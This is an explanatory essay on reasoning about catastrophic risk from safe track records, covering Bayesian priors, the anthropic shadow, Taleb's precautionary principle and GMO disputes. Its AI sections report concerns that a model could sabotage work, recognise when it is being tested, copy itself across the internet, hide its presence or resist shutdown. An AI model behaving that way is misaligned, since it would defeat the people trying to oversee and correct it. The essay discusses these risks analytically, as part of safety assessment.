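Suppose an expert thinks the hazard is the same at every exposure and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, so for a single exposure she estimates the same chance of survival as someone who knows the hazard is 1%. Over a hundred exposures, however, a known hazard of 1% gives a 37% chance of survival, while her estimate is 53%, the average of 90% (if the hazard is low) and 15% (if it is high). Over a thousand exposures, the chance is 0.004% with the known hazard and 18% with the uncertain one, and nearly all of that 18% comes from the possibility that the hazard is low.

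In general, over two or more exposures, an uncertain but constant hazard gives a higher probability of survival than a known hazard equal to its average. The uncertainty doesn't reduce the actual danger, but the forecast includes the chance that the true hazard is below average. The comparison also assumes that uncertainty leaves the average unchanged, whereas Taleb and colleagues argue that under fat tails more uncertainty raises the hazard itself.

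In the extreme case, someone considers every hazard from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the chance of surviving n exposures is 1/(n+1). One way to show this is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for the hazard and another for each exposure, with ruin occurring whenever an exposure's number falls below the hazard. Everyone survives only if the hazard is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance of surviving ten exposures is therefore 9.1%, and the chance of surviving a hundred is 1%. If the hazard were known to be one half, which is the average here, those chances would be one in 1,024 and about one in 10^30.

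These survival chances match those for a hazard that falls as 1/(k+1) at the kth exposure. After 99 safe exposures, someone who began with this even spread of belief should put the chance of ruin at the next one at 1 in 101. The safe exposures make high values of the hazard less likely, though the true hazard has not changed. The survival probability still tends to zero, but far more slowly than under a known constant hazard.

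### Allowing for no risk at all

Spreading belief evenly over hazards from 0 to 1 gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero. Suppose someone instead puts half his belief on zero and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. His chance of surviving n exposures is then 1/2 + 1/(2(n+1)), which approaches one half as n grows. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the chance of surviving forever equals the initial belief that the hazard is zero. Anyone who says eventual ruin is certain has therefore already ruled out a zero hazard, which can't be done by arithmetic alone.

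Safe exposures strengthen the belief that there is no risk. If there is no risk, a hundred exposures were certain to be safe, while under the alternative the chance that all of them would be safe was 1 in 101. Even odds therefore become 101 to 1, and that belief rises from 50% to 99%.

The same limit applies to software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates how confident an assessor can be that a program will run without failing for a given number of future uses. As that number grows, the conservative estimate of this confidence falls toward the lowest probability, after testing, that the program has no faults. If the program has failed even once, the estimate falls toward zero.

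The 99% depends heavily on how the initial belief in "some risk" was spread across possible hazards. An even spread assigned half of that belief to hazards above 50%, which a hundred safe exposures almost rule out. Ruin arguments usually concern small hazards. If the only alternative to no risk is a hazard of one in ten thousand, a hundred safe exposures would be 99% likely even with that hazard, so the belief in no risk rises only from 50% to 50.2%. Reaching 99% would take about 46,000 safe exposures.

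| Starting belief | Belief in no risk after 100 safe exposures | Chance of ruin in the next 100 | Chance of ruin in the next 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0 | 49.8% | 99.9% |
| 1% no risk, 99% even spread | 50.5% | 24.6% | 49.4% |
| 50% no risk, 50% even spread | 99.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% no risk, 50% a hazard of 1 in 10,000 | 50.2% | 0.5% | 49.7% |

All four people have seen the same hundred safe exposures. The last two agree about the next hundred, but their estimates for the next hundred thousand differ by a factor of fifty.

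No starting belief, or prior, is neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* shows that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates of the chance of an event that has not yet happened. After a hundred safe exposures, the even spread gives about a 1% chance of ruin at the next one, the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.5%, and a third gives exactly zero. The paper recommends building a candid prior from whatever information exists about the problem, rather than a deliberately pessimistic one.

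Engineers who assess dangerous machines often prefer some pessimism because they have little information. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that for catastrophic failures, they will in effect only collect failure-free data. In its method, the assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the hazard is below one in a thousand, and then finds the worst complete prior that fits it. Before any trials, that prior puts the remaining 10% on certain failure, so the expected hazard is about 10%. After 1,000 safe trials, no prior that fits the stated belief gives an expected hazard much above 0.1%. The assessor still needs grounds for the 90% confidence, which are hard to find for a technology that nobody has used before.

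### Exposures that share a flaw

Repeated exposures may share a single risk. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause ruin at the first use. If the first use goes well, there is no flaw, and the next ninety-nine uses carry no risk. A hundred uses therefore carry the same 1% risk as one, whereas a hundred independent 1% risks would compound to about 63%.

Survival chances still multiply, with a hazard of 1% for the first use and 0 for each later use. Applying the 1% to the later uses as well would be a mistake.

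A shared flaw caps the total risk at the chance that the flaw exists, but this cap is less useful if the flaw rarely causes ruin. Suppose the chance that it exists is 1%. If the flaw causes ruin in one use out of ten, a single use carries a 0.1% risk and a hundred uses carry just under 1%, whereas a hundred independent risks of 0.1% would compound to 9.5%. If it causes ruin in one use out of ten thousand, the first hundred uses carry almost the same risk as they would if the risks were independent. The total still can't exceed 1%, but it takes tens of thousands of uses for the cap to matter.

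The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* gives an example with two guns. One fires 999 times in a thousand and the other once in a thousand, and the player picks one at random. The first pull has a 50% chance of killing him. If he survives, he almost certainly holds the safer gun, so a second pull of the same gun carries a risk of only 0.2%. His chance of surviving both pulls is therefore about 50%, whereas it would be 25% if each pull carried an independent 50% risk.

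A safe record can also be less informative when test results are correlated. If each test tends to repeat the result of the one before, a thousand successes may be little more evidence of safety than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, under some prior beliefs, a cautious assessor's confidence must eventually fall as successes accumulate. A very long unbroken run may mean that the results are closely linked, in which case a system that is not quite good enough could have produced it.

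Taleb and colleagues write that interdependence raises the probability of ruin, ultimately to certainty. They mean links between the parts of a system that let one failure spread to others, as among financial firms in 2008. A link between successive exposures can lower the total risk, as with the hidden flaw, or raise it if each exposure does damage that makes the next more dangerous, as repeated flights fatigue an aircraft's metal.

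### The Russian roulette fallacy

Taleb and colleagues use the name "Russian roulette fallacy" for the argument that an activity must be safe because it has not yet caused ruin. A game of Russian roulette is not safe just because nobody died last time. They criticise a defence of genetically modified crops based on the claim that the potato and other New World plants reached the Old World from the sixteenth century onward without environmental disaster. They reply that even many trials without ruin do not indicate that the next one will be safe, and that ruling out a small risk takes a very large sample.

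The roulette example makes this seem more decisive than it is, because the player already knows the risk and learns nothing from surviving. Suppose instead that he picks up a six-chambered revolver that is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet, and spins the cylinder before each pull. The chance that the gun is empty rises to 55% after one safe pull and 86% after ten. Each safe pull multiplies the odds that it is empty by 6/5, because he was certain to survive the pull if the gun was empty but had only a five in six chance if it was loaded.

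If the gun has ten thousand chambers instead, ten safe pulls raise the chance that it is empty from 50% to about 50.02%. The warning is sound here, since anyone reassured by ten safe pulls would be badly mistaken. But the pulls are still evidence, so "does not indicate safety" fairly describes how little they prove but is false if it means that they prove nothing.

Taleb and colleagues also use past survival as evidence when it supports their case. They trust nature because of its long record, and say that nobody can ignore the statistical significance of so large a sample. Their disagreement with the defenders of genetically modified crops is therefore about how many comparable trials there have been. Farmers have grown potatoes for a very long time, but those harvests may not count as trials of a tomato with a fish gene.

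They also argue that evidence-based methods can't work for ruin, because the evidence arrives too late. Evidence from the ruin itself would, but people can study safe exposures, smaller accidents and near misses before ruin happens.

### What a run without failures can prove

If a disaster has not occurred in n patients, that record can establish at most that its probability is below about 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report that an operation has had no complications.

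The three comes from setting the survival probability in the compounding formula, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%. This gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty safe operations therefore put an upper limit of about 10% on the hazard, 300 lower it to about 1%, and 30,000 lower it to about one in ten thousand. The 95% means that if the hazard were at or above the limit, a clean run this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the hazard has a 95% probability of being below the limit, a claim that would again require a prior.

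For nuclear war, the same calculation puts the yearly hazard below about 3.7% after eighty years without one, assuming the hazard stayed constant. That rules out the 37% implied by Snow's prediction of war, but not Rendall's figure of about 1% or Hellman's more optimistic 0.2%. The dispute between those last two is the one that matters for policy.

Treating the limit as an estimate distorts further calculations. Someone who has seen thirty safe exposures and puts the full 10% into the compounding formula gets a 96% chance of ruin over the next thirty. If they instead start by considering every risk per exposure from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is hardly optimistic, and then update on the thirty safe exposures, they get 49%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies.

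The limit also no longer holds if later exposures differ in kind from earlier ones. Thirty safe operations with one technique put no limit on the risk of a new technique. In a financial example from Taleb and colleagues, economic data from the 1980s onward were so stable that people called the period "the great moderation". Firms were becoming more closely connected at the same time, and people who relied on the record were unprepared for 2008. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars, in which a separate safety subsystem is supposed to handle the errors of the machine-learning software that drives the car. Changing that software changes the errors it makes, so the subsystem's record no longer strictly applies.

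### The anthropic shadow

Some scholars think that past survival is an even worse guide to extinction risk, because nobody can observe a past in which everyone died. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate catastrophic risks because there are histories they could not have observed, which it calls the anthropic shadow.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of twenty such planets, ten would on average have an eruption, and life would survive on one of those ten. That leaves eleven inhabited planets, only one of which has an eruption in its past. Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption from these planets' histories would get 1 in 11, but the true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. This factor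 is larger for deadlier events. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

They apply this mainly to natural hazards for which the evidence comes from the earth's record, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Humans could never discover that an asteroid 100 km across had struck within the last million years. Evidence from outside that record, such as a telescope survey of the asteroids now in orbit, can avoid the problem.

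Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, used similar reasoning about fears that a particle collider might destroy the planet. They considered it biased to infer that such catastrophes are rare in nature from the earth's survival for billions of years, so they looked for an argument that did not rely on survival. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could strike. The earth formed rather late, which suggests that the catastrophes are rare.

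Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to have unusually quiet histories but denies that their risk estimates are too low. Suppose a planet's inhabitants find that eruptions occurred in about one in eleven of the past twenty periods. According to the anthropic shadow argument, they should suspect that the true chance per period is one half. But the planet would have had only about a 1 in 156,000 chance of surviving all twenty periods if that were true, compared with about 18% if the true chance were 1 in 11. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower figure. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the bias in the historical record, so the inhabitants should believe the frequency they find.

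Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) q^k. The factor q^k does not contain p, so it cancels when the inhabitants compare one value of p with another. They can therefore estimate p as if the eruptions had been harmless. For an event that kills everyone, the record contains no cases, and Thomas compares such a record to a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row. The observer should conclude that heads is very unlikely, even if he would not have been around to see it.

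The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, whose life does not depend on volcanoes on Earth. She can clearly treat Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason for him to draw a different conclusion.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses its two guns to make the same point. One commenter first argued that a player who survives the first pull learns nothing about which gun he holds, because he could not have observed any other outcome. On that view, he has no reason to prefer either gun for the second pull. But if he keeps his gun, his chance of surviving both pulls is about 50%. If he switches, he is sure to use the dangerous gun once and his chance is about one in a thousand, so an outside observer would bet on the player who keeps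 his gun.

The dispute is not entirely settled. Thomas relies on a contested view of how people should reason when they don't know which person they are. The essay, whose author reports being extremely uncertain, finds that the shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planets' histories. That is a very specific choice of comparison, and without a reason for it, the replies seem stronger. If they are right, humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival count as ordinary evidence, and the rule of three puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below about one in 67,000. This record sets no comparable limit on the risk from technologies that have existed for only a few years.

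### Evidence from an AI model already in use

AI developers and their reviewers now rely on short safe records of this sort. A risk report by the AI company Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, assessed this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

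Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who chose it could have meant anything from 0% to just under 50%. Anthropic followed up individually with the five people who at first gave higher answers, and METR thought this could push people toward answers that implied less risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

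METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It changed its assessment because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

This is better evidence than bare survival, because people would probably notice the ability before it led to a catastrophe. How much better depends on how likely they were to notice. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. If users would have had a 90% chance of revealing it by now, the fact that they haven't lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 1%. If they would have had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls to about 9%.

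METR had also considered public use in an earlier review of a report on the risk that the same model might sabotage work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. The lack of incidents is weaker evidence here, since successful sabotage might go unnoticed. METR was also concerned that the model might recognise when it was being tested. If so, many tests could share the same flaw, and passing all of them would be little more evidence of safety than passing one.

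Because this kind of evidence exists only after a release, it can justify keeping a model in use but can't inform the decision to release it. It is also of limited help in deciding whether to release the next model. The May review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR states that the review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. If Opus 4.6 caused no catastrophe because it was incapable of causing one, its record gives no reassurance about a successor that may be able to.

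Even a modest step between models can weaken the inference. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the changes in scale and training too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. METR wanted Anthropic to support the claim with evidence, such as earlier experiments in which similar changes had little effect on a model's behaviour.

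## Fat tails and the precautionary principle for systemic harm

People have to decide whether to use a new technology before its record is long enough to rule out a small risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues wrote their precautionary principle for such decisions. They argue that if people suspect an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents have to supply the proof.

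They limit this rule to systemic harm, meaning harm that spreads through connections until it can affect the whole system, and to cases that could end in irreversible ruin. For other risks, they recommend ordinary risk management, which weighs likely gains against likely losses. For example, people had reason to avoid cigarettes as a precaution long before there was proof of harm, but smoking can't wipe out humanity, so people could weigh that reason against other considerations.

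### Thin and fat tails

The tails of a probability distribution are its extremes. When a distribution has fat tails, as wealth does, one extreme case can outweigh all the others combined. If a thousand adults own $100,000 each on average and someone with $100 billion joins them, the newcomer owns 99.9% of the group's total wealth. Body weight has thin tails, so no single person adds much to the total. If the thousand adults weigh 70 kg on average and someone weighing 600 kg, close to the human record, joins them, the newcomer makes up less than 1% of the group's total weight.

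Taleb and colleagues draw the line at what mathematicians call the subexponential class. Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent losses from the same distribution. The distribution is subexponential if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞

The chance that two fat-tailed losses together exceed some very high level is about twice the chance that a single loss does, because either could be the huge one while the other adds almost nothing. For example, if two strangers own $10 billion between them, one is almost certainly a billionaire and the other has far less. Weight is not fat-tailed, so two strangers who weigh 260 kg between them are probably both heavy.

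The exponential distribution, by comparison, has thin tails. If the average loss is 1, the ratio is 1 + x, which keeps growing as x increases. At twenty times the average it is 21, because a total that large is much more likely to come from two fairly large losses than from one enormous loss.

The condition concerns only very large values of x. Taleb stressed this in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* when the blogger Adam Merberg disputed the paper's wording. Strictly, no count of deaths can meet it, since x can't exceed the number of people alive. The condition is an idealisation for harms whose worst case is vastly larger than their usual size.

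Taleb and colleagues then cross thin and fat tails with local and systemic exposure:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

### How uncertainty can raise the risk of ruin

For a single exposure, uncertainty about the hazard doesn't change the chance of ruin as long as the average hazard stays the same. Taleb and colleagues instead consider uncertainty about how large an action's effects will be. They keep the average effect fixed and widen the spread around it, which puts more probability beyond the fatal point.

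Suppose ruin lies ten units below an action's average effect. One forecaster models the effect with a thin-tailed normal curve, and another uses a fat-tailed curve, Student's t with two degrees of freedom. The curves look similar in the middle. With a spread of 1, half of all outcomes fall within 0.67 units of the average on the normal curve and within 0.82 on the t curve. On the t curve, the chance of falling more than k spreads below the average is ½(1 − k/√(k² + 2)). Doubling the spread to 2 puts ruin five spreads below the average instead of ten.

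| Curve | Chance of ruin, spread of 1 | Chance of ruin, spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 1 in 10^23 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| Fat-tailed | 1 in 203 | 1 in 53 |

The chance of ruin rises by a much larger proportion under the normal curve, but it stays tiny. Under the fat-tailed curve, it rises from 0.5% to 1.9%, an absolute increase nearly fifty thousand times as large. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people who distrust climate models should want more caution about the climate, because a less reliable model leaves a greater chance of disaster.

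This reasoning assumes that the average outcome is safe. If the average outcome is ruin, a wider spread improves the chance of survival. For example, if outcomes are normally distributed with a mean one unit beyond the fatal point, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the chance of survival from 16% to 31%. The alternatives to an action are also uncertain, so uncertainty favours abstaining only if abstaining has the smaller tail risk.

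The economist Martin Weitzman published a related result in 2009, which he called the dismal theorem. He considered a forecaster who believes that consumption growth follows a normal curve but must estimate the curve's spread from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate gives the forecast fat tails. With a standard prior and three observations, the forecast has the same shape as the fat-tailed curve above.

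Let Y be the change in the logarithm of consumption. An extra unit of future consumption is worth e^(−γY) times as much as one today, where γ, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A severe loss makes this factor very large, and if the distribution of Y has fat tails, the factor's average is infinite. People would apparently have to give up unlimited consumption today to secure a little after a catastrophe.

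Weitzman did not take that literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, tied to the value people place on survival, and showed that the answer depends heavily on that minimum. He concluded that cost-benefit analyses of climate change are far less certain than they look. Taleb and colleagues go further and reject cost-benefit analysis for ruin, because they treat the harm as infinite.

Neither argument from fat tails requires repetition. In the example, one action with a spread of 2 carries about as much risk as 190 exposures at one in ten thousand each. Risks can also compound without fat tails. A pull at Russian roulette is a yes-or-no event, and Taleb and colleagues list the distribution of such an event as the thinnest-tailed of all. Their table therefore conflicts with their argument about repeated exposures. By the formal definition, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of human extinction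 is a thin-tailed systemic risk. They classify such risks in the table as safe with calculated risks, but their argument about repeated exposures implies that this one is unsafe.

### Crops, nuclear power and crossing the road

Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops. Modified plants can cross with wild ones, and nobody can then separate them. Farmers also grow single varieties over huge areas, and people eat maize in many processed foods. By 2014, almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified. Taleb and colleagues argue that a harmful variety from traditional breeding tends to die out locally, whereas an engineered one can reach much of the world before generations of farmers have tested it.

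The precautionary principle does not cover nuclear power in small amounts. A meltdown can do great damage, but scientists have studied the risks at length and the damage is far from global, so it makes sense to weigh harms against benefits. Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle to nuclear power in large amounts, and they leave the boundary between small and large to direct analysis. They also exempt vaccination, which they think poses no systemic risk.

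Critics often complain that such a principle would stop anyone from crossing the road, since nothing is totally safe. Taleb and colleagues reply that people don't cross blindfolded, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's. Road deaths are thin-tailed across a population, and other people can learn from an accident. They say progress has always come from tinkering in which mistakes stay small, and that the principle still allows this.

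That answers the complaint about everyday risks, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a harder objection. He wrote that the principle threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). Doing without a technology can be dangerous too, possibly on a global scale. Lusk (2014), in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, cites a similar point by the writer Stuart Hayashi, who compared the case against modified crops to an experiment without a control group. The relevant quantity is the risk these crops add compared with other ways of growing food.

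In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2014) likewise argued that banning modified crops would mean relying more on other methods, which might carry greater risks. Taleb and colleagues say that defending modified crops as a remedy for hunger is no different from urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and suggest turning less American maize into ethanol. That is a good reply if cheap and safe remedies exist, but it doesn't help with a danger that only a new technology could remove.

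Alan Forrester generalises this objection in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch. He argues that existing knowledge may already contain errors that could destroy civilisation, and that refusing everything not known to be safe leaves those errors in place. Deutsch's remedy is to get better at finding and correcting errors. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stagnation is dangerous if the present state carries risk.

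Forrester also denies that evolution limits harm, and cites the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population. But Europe recovered, so the example does not fully support his claim. Taleb and colleagues would say that nature produces terrible local and regional disasters but rarely threatens the whole system.

When a threat of ruin already exists, Taleb and colleagues prefer removing its cause to adding a new intervention, which may create new systemic risks. They also recommend barriers that stop shocks from spreading. This advice is sensible if people can return to an earlier, safer state, but it is less useful against an asteroid or a natural pandemic, where the danger doesn't come from an activity that anyone could stop.

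### Who decides that a risk of ruin is genuine?

Most of the argument over crops is about whether they could cause ruin at all. In an essay for Big Think, the risk expert David Ropeik wrote that the studies Taleb and colleagues cite suggest possible harm to health, but nothing like human extinction. He argued that almost anything could carry unknown dangers, and asked why the principle should single out crops when finance and air travel also connect the world. A note from the Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, reconstructs the feared scenario, in which a modified gene makes a crop so desirable that farmers plant it everywhere, then a new disease destroys the crop and people starve. The lab objects that this scenario ignores biological constraints.

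In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) denied that they need evidence of harm. They told Charles, a biologist, that analysts can judge whether harm would spread by studying how a system's parts connect. They pointed to bank failures, power cuts and epidemics, which spread in different ways but all travel through connections. This can show how far a harm might reach, but someone still has to find out whether there is any harm, because a harmless gene can spread as widely as a deadly one.

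Novella doubts that modified crops could cause harm on the scale of ruin. He notes that even invasive species, which he considers far riskier, can devastate an ecosystem without destroying it, because a new equilibrium forms. Taleb and colleagues argue that harm grows faster than the shock that causes it, so a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as much as a fall from one metre. Novella replies that, by the same reasoning, a hundred falls from one foot would probably leave a person unhurt, while a single fall from a hundred feet might kill. He thinks modified crops resemble the short falls, so releasing more of them need not add up to ruin.

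Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, questions whether genetically modified crops belong in a single category. He compares two potatoes that lack the same type of starch. Breeders made Amflora by inserting DNA and Super by causing mutations. He sees no reason to fear a field of Amflora but not a field of Super. In *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category*, written for the Genetic Literacy Project, he adds that traditional breeding once produced a highly toxic potato called Lenape, and recommends testing every new variety regardless of how it was made.

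Taleb and colleagues had told Charles that the process is what matters, because breeders make small changes and select among the results over time, while genetic engineers make targeted changes that skip this testing. Taleb and colleagues cited a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences that ranks methods by how likely they are to have unintended effects. Three of the four methods it ranks as riskiest involve genetic engineering.

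The ranking only partly supports them, however. Mutation breeding, which their definition of a GMO leaves out, ranked highest. One form of engineering, which uses a bacterium to move DNA between closely related species, ranked below ordinary crossing of such species. They answered that the order might differ for effects on whole organisms and ecosystems, which is possible, but biologists would have to establish it.

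Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, who wrote *The Precautionary Principle*, now say on their project page that by GMOs they mean transgenics, crops that have received a transferred gene. This definition excludes plants in which breeders have only switched off a gene, but it doesn't explain why Amflora should be more dangerous than Super.

Taleb and colleagues told Charles that many of his requests for biological citations missed the point, since nobody consults a carpenter about the odds at roulette, even though a carpenter helped build the wheel. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked this analogy, though he said he felt unmoored in the wider debate. A reader of his blog replied that anyone who wants to know whether a real wheel is fair should learn how it was built.

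The reader has the stronger argument. We can use probability theory to work out what follows from a hazard of one in ten thousand, but not to establish that a particular crop carries one. Taleb's own list of rational objections includes showing that an exposure has thin tails or no systemic effects, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without knowing the subject.

Experts may also have reasons to play down a danger. Another of Gelman's readers recalled that nuclear scientists underestimated the dangers of radiation for years, partly because their careers depended on the work. Yet some threshold of evidence seems unavoidable, since somebody can always imagine a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) proposes that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Novella broadly accepts near-zero tolerance for risks of human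 extinction, but would run an experiment with a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the earth if success meant cheap, clean fusion power. It would take about 693 billion such experiments to make ruin more likely than not.

In practice, an institution has to choose the threshold. In December 2015 the Supreme Court of the Philippines stopped field trials of a genetically modified aubergine, and Taleb and colleagues list the ruling on their project page as an application of their principle. In *GMO Scared*, Vistan (2025) criticises the court for making policy with its own version of the precautionary principle, in a country that had no specific law on such crops. He also objects that the judges appeared to question the safety of GMOs in general when the case was about trials of one crop. The court set the ruling aside as moot in July 2016.

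### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

The paper's two main test cases are crops and nuclear power, and the project page also covers climate. Other writers have applied precaution to AI. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it could cause extinction. They start from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

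The Rio wording is much weaker than the ruin version. Under it, governments should not wait for proof of danger before taking precautions, whereas Taleb and colleagues forbid an action until it is almost certainly safe. Tagliabue had accused them of rewriting the principle in just this way. Critics of AI regulation quoted by Druzin and colleagues think even the weaker version goes too far, because AI has substantial benefits and the danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein, whose work such critics rely on, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He would take precautions against them by the least costly means.

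In one passage, Druzin and colleagues come closer to the ruin version. They argue that states should not authorise AI products until people fully understand the products' possible harms, including any existential threat, and that developers should carry the burden of proof. They concede that reversing the burden lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

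The ruin version would apply to AI only if the harm could spread, could not be undone, and would come without a smaller warning people could learn from. Harm from AI can spread because a developer can run millions of copies of one model, so a single flaw can affect all of them. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files it has published. Druzin and colleagues add that a superintelligent system might copy itself across the internet until no central switch could turn it off.

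People disagree about how well society could contain such a system. Druzin and colleagues say that the barriers to building advanced AI are falling fast, which makes its spread harder to control. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the future of AI is within collective control, perhaps more so than pandemics or nuclear war, but still recommends the precautionary principle. Collective control would weaken the case for a ban only if people could notice a failure and agree to stop it before it became global.

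Extinction would be irreversible, and a takeover by a system that resists correction might be too. Most AI failures can be corrected. When a chatbot gives bad advice, for example, its developer can fix it, and other developers can learn from the mistake.

It is harder to say whether small failures would teach people enough to prevent a fatal one. Taleb and colleagues praise the internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps as systems that grew through small changes tested in the real world. AI developers also improve their models partly by releasing them and fixing faults. This works if a dangerous flaw first appears in milder forms. Druzin and colleagues fear that humanity may have "only one shot", because people who had lost control of a system acting against their interests could not correct the mistake. They also suggest that a superintelligent system might hide its presence until it was too late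 to switch it off. In that case, years of minor failures could leave people unprepared.

A system able to escape control, copy itself and overpower humanity would meet all the conditions. A model without those abilities would not meet them just because it is also called AI, in the same way that a modified potato doesn't threaten civilisation just because the law groups it with other modified crops. Applying the principle to a particular model therefore requires evidence about what that model, and any system it could help to build, can do.

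## Whether extinction counts as an infinite or overriding loss

If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit, so even a single exposure is unacceptable. This argument for zero tolerance does not depend on repetition or fat tails. Taleb and colleagues make it in the same paper as their argument about repeated exposures. It is much shorter than that argument, but infinity is hard to use in a decision, mostly for reasons familiar from Pascal's wager.

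### The argument from infinite harm

Taleb and colleagues measure a harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Extinction lasts forever, so the harm is infinite.
2. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite.
3. The possible gains from an action are always finite.
4. So no gain can justify any chance of extinction, and weighing costs against benefits is useless.

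They also support the first premise by arguing that destroying all of humanity is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because it would also end a future that people value. That is plausible, but it shows only that complete destruction is far worse, and they need it to be infinitely worse.

If we measure harm by how long it lasts, every person's death is an infinite loss, and so is the extinction of a beetle species, because both are permanent. But when Taleb and colleagues answer the objection about crossing the road, they treat a pedestrian's death as a limited loss, partly because a human life is "bounded in duration". On that view, a death takes away the years the person would otherwise have lived, so extinction would take away the years humanity would otherwise have lived. The first premise then holds only if there are infinitely many of those years.

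### How much future is there to lose?

The loss is finite on average if some danger always remains. If unavoidable causes have at least a chance h of ending humanity each year, humanity will last at most 1/h more years on average, just as the roulette player lasts an average of 1/p pulls. The forum comment *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* considers a model in which the risk never drops below one in ten thousand, which it interprets as a yearly risk. Humanity would then have about a 10^−43 chance of lasting another million years, and would last about ten thousand more years on average.

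The two arguments for zero tolerance are therefore hard to combine. Repetition makes ruin certain if the hazard stays above some fixed level. But if it stays there whatever people decide, the expected length of the future is finite, and so is the expected loss from extinction. Taleb and colleagues could answer that most of the hazard comes from activities people can stop, though the risk from asteroids would remain.

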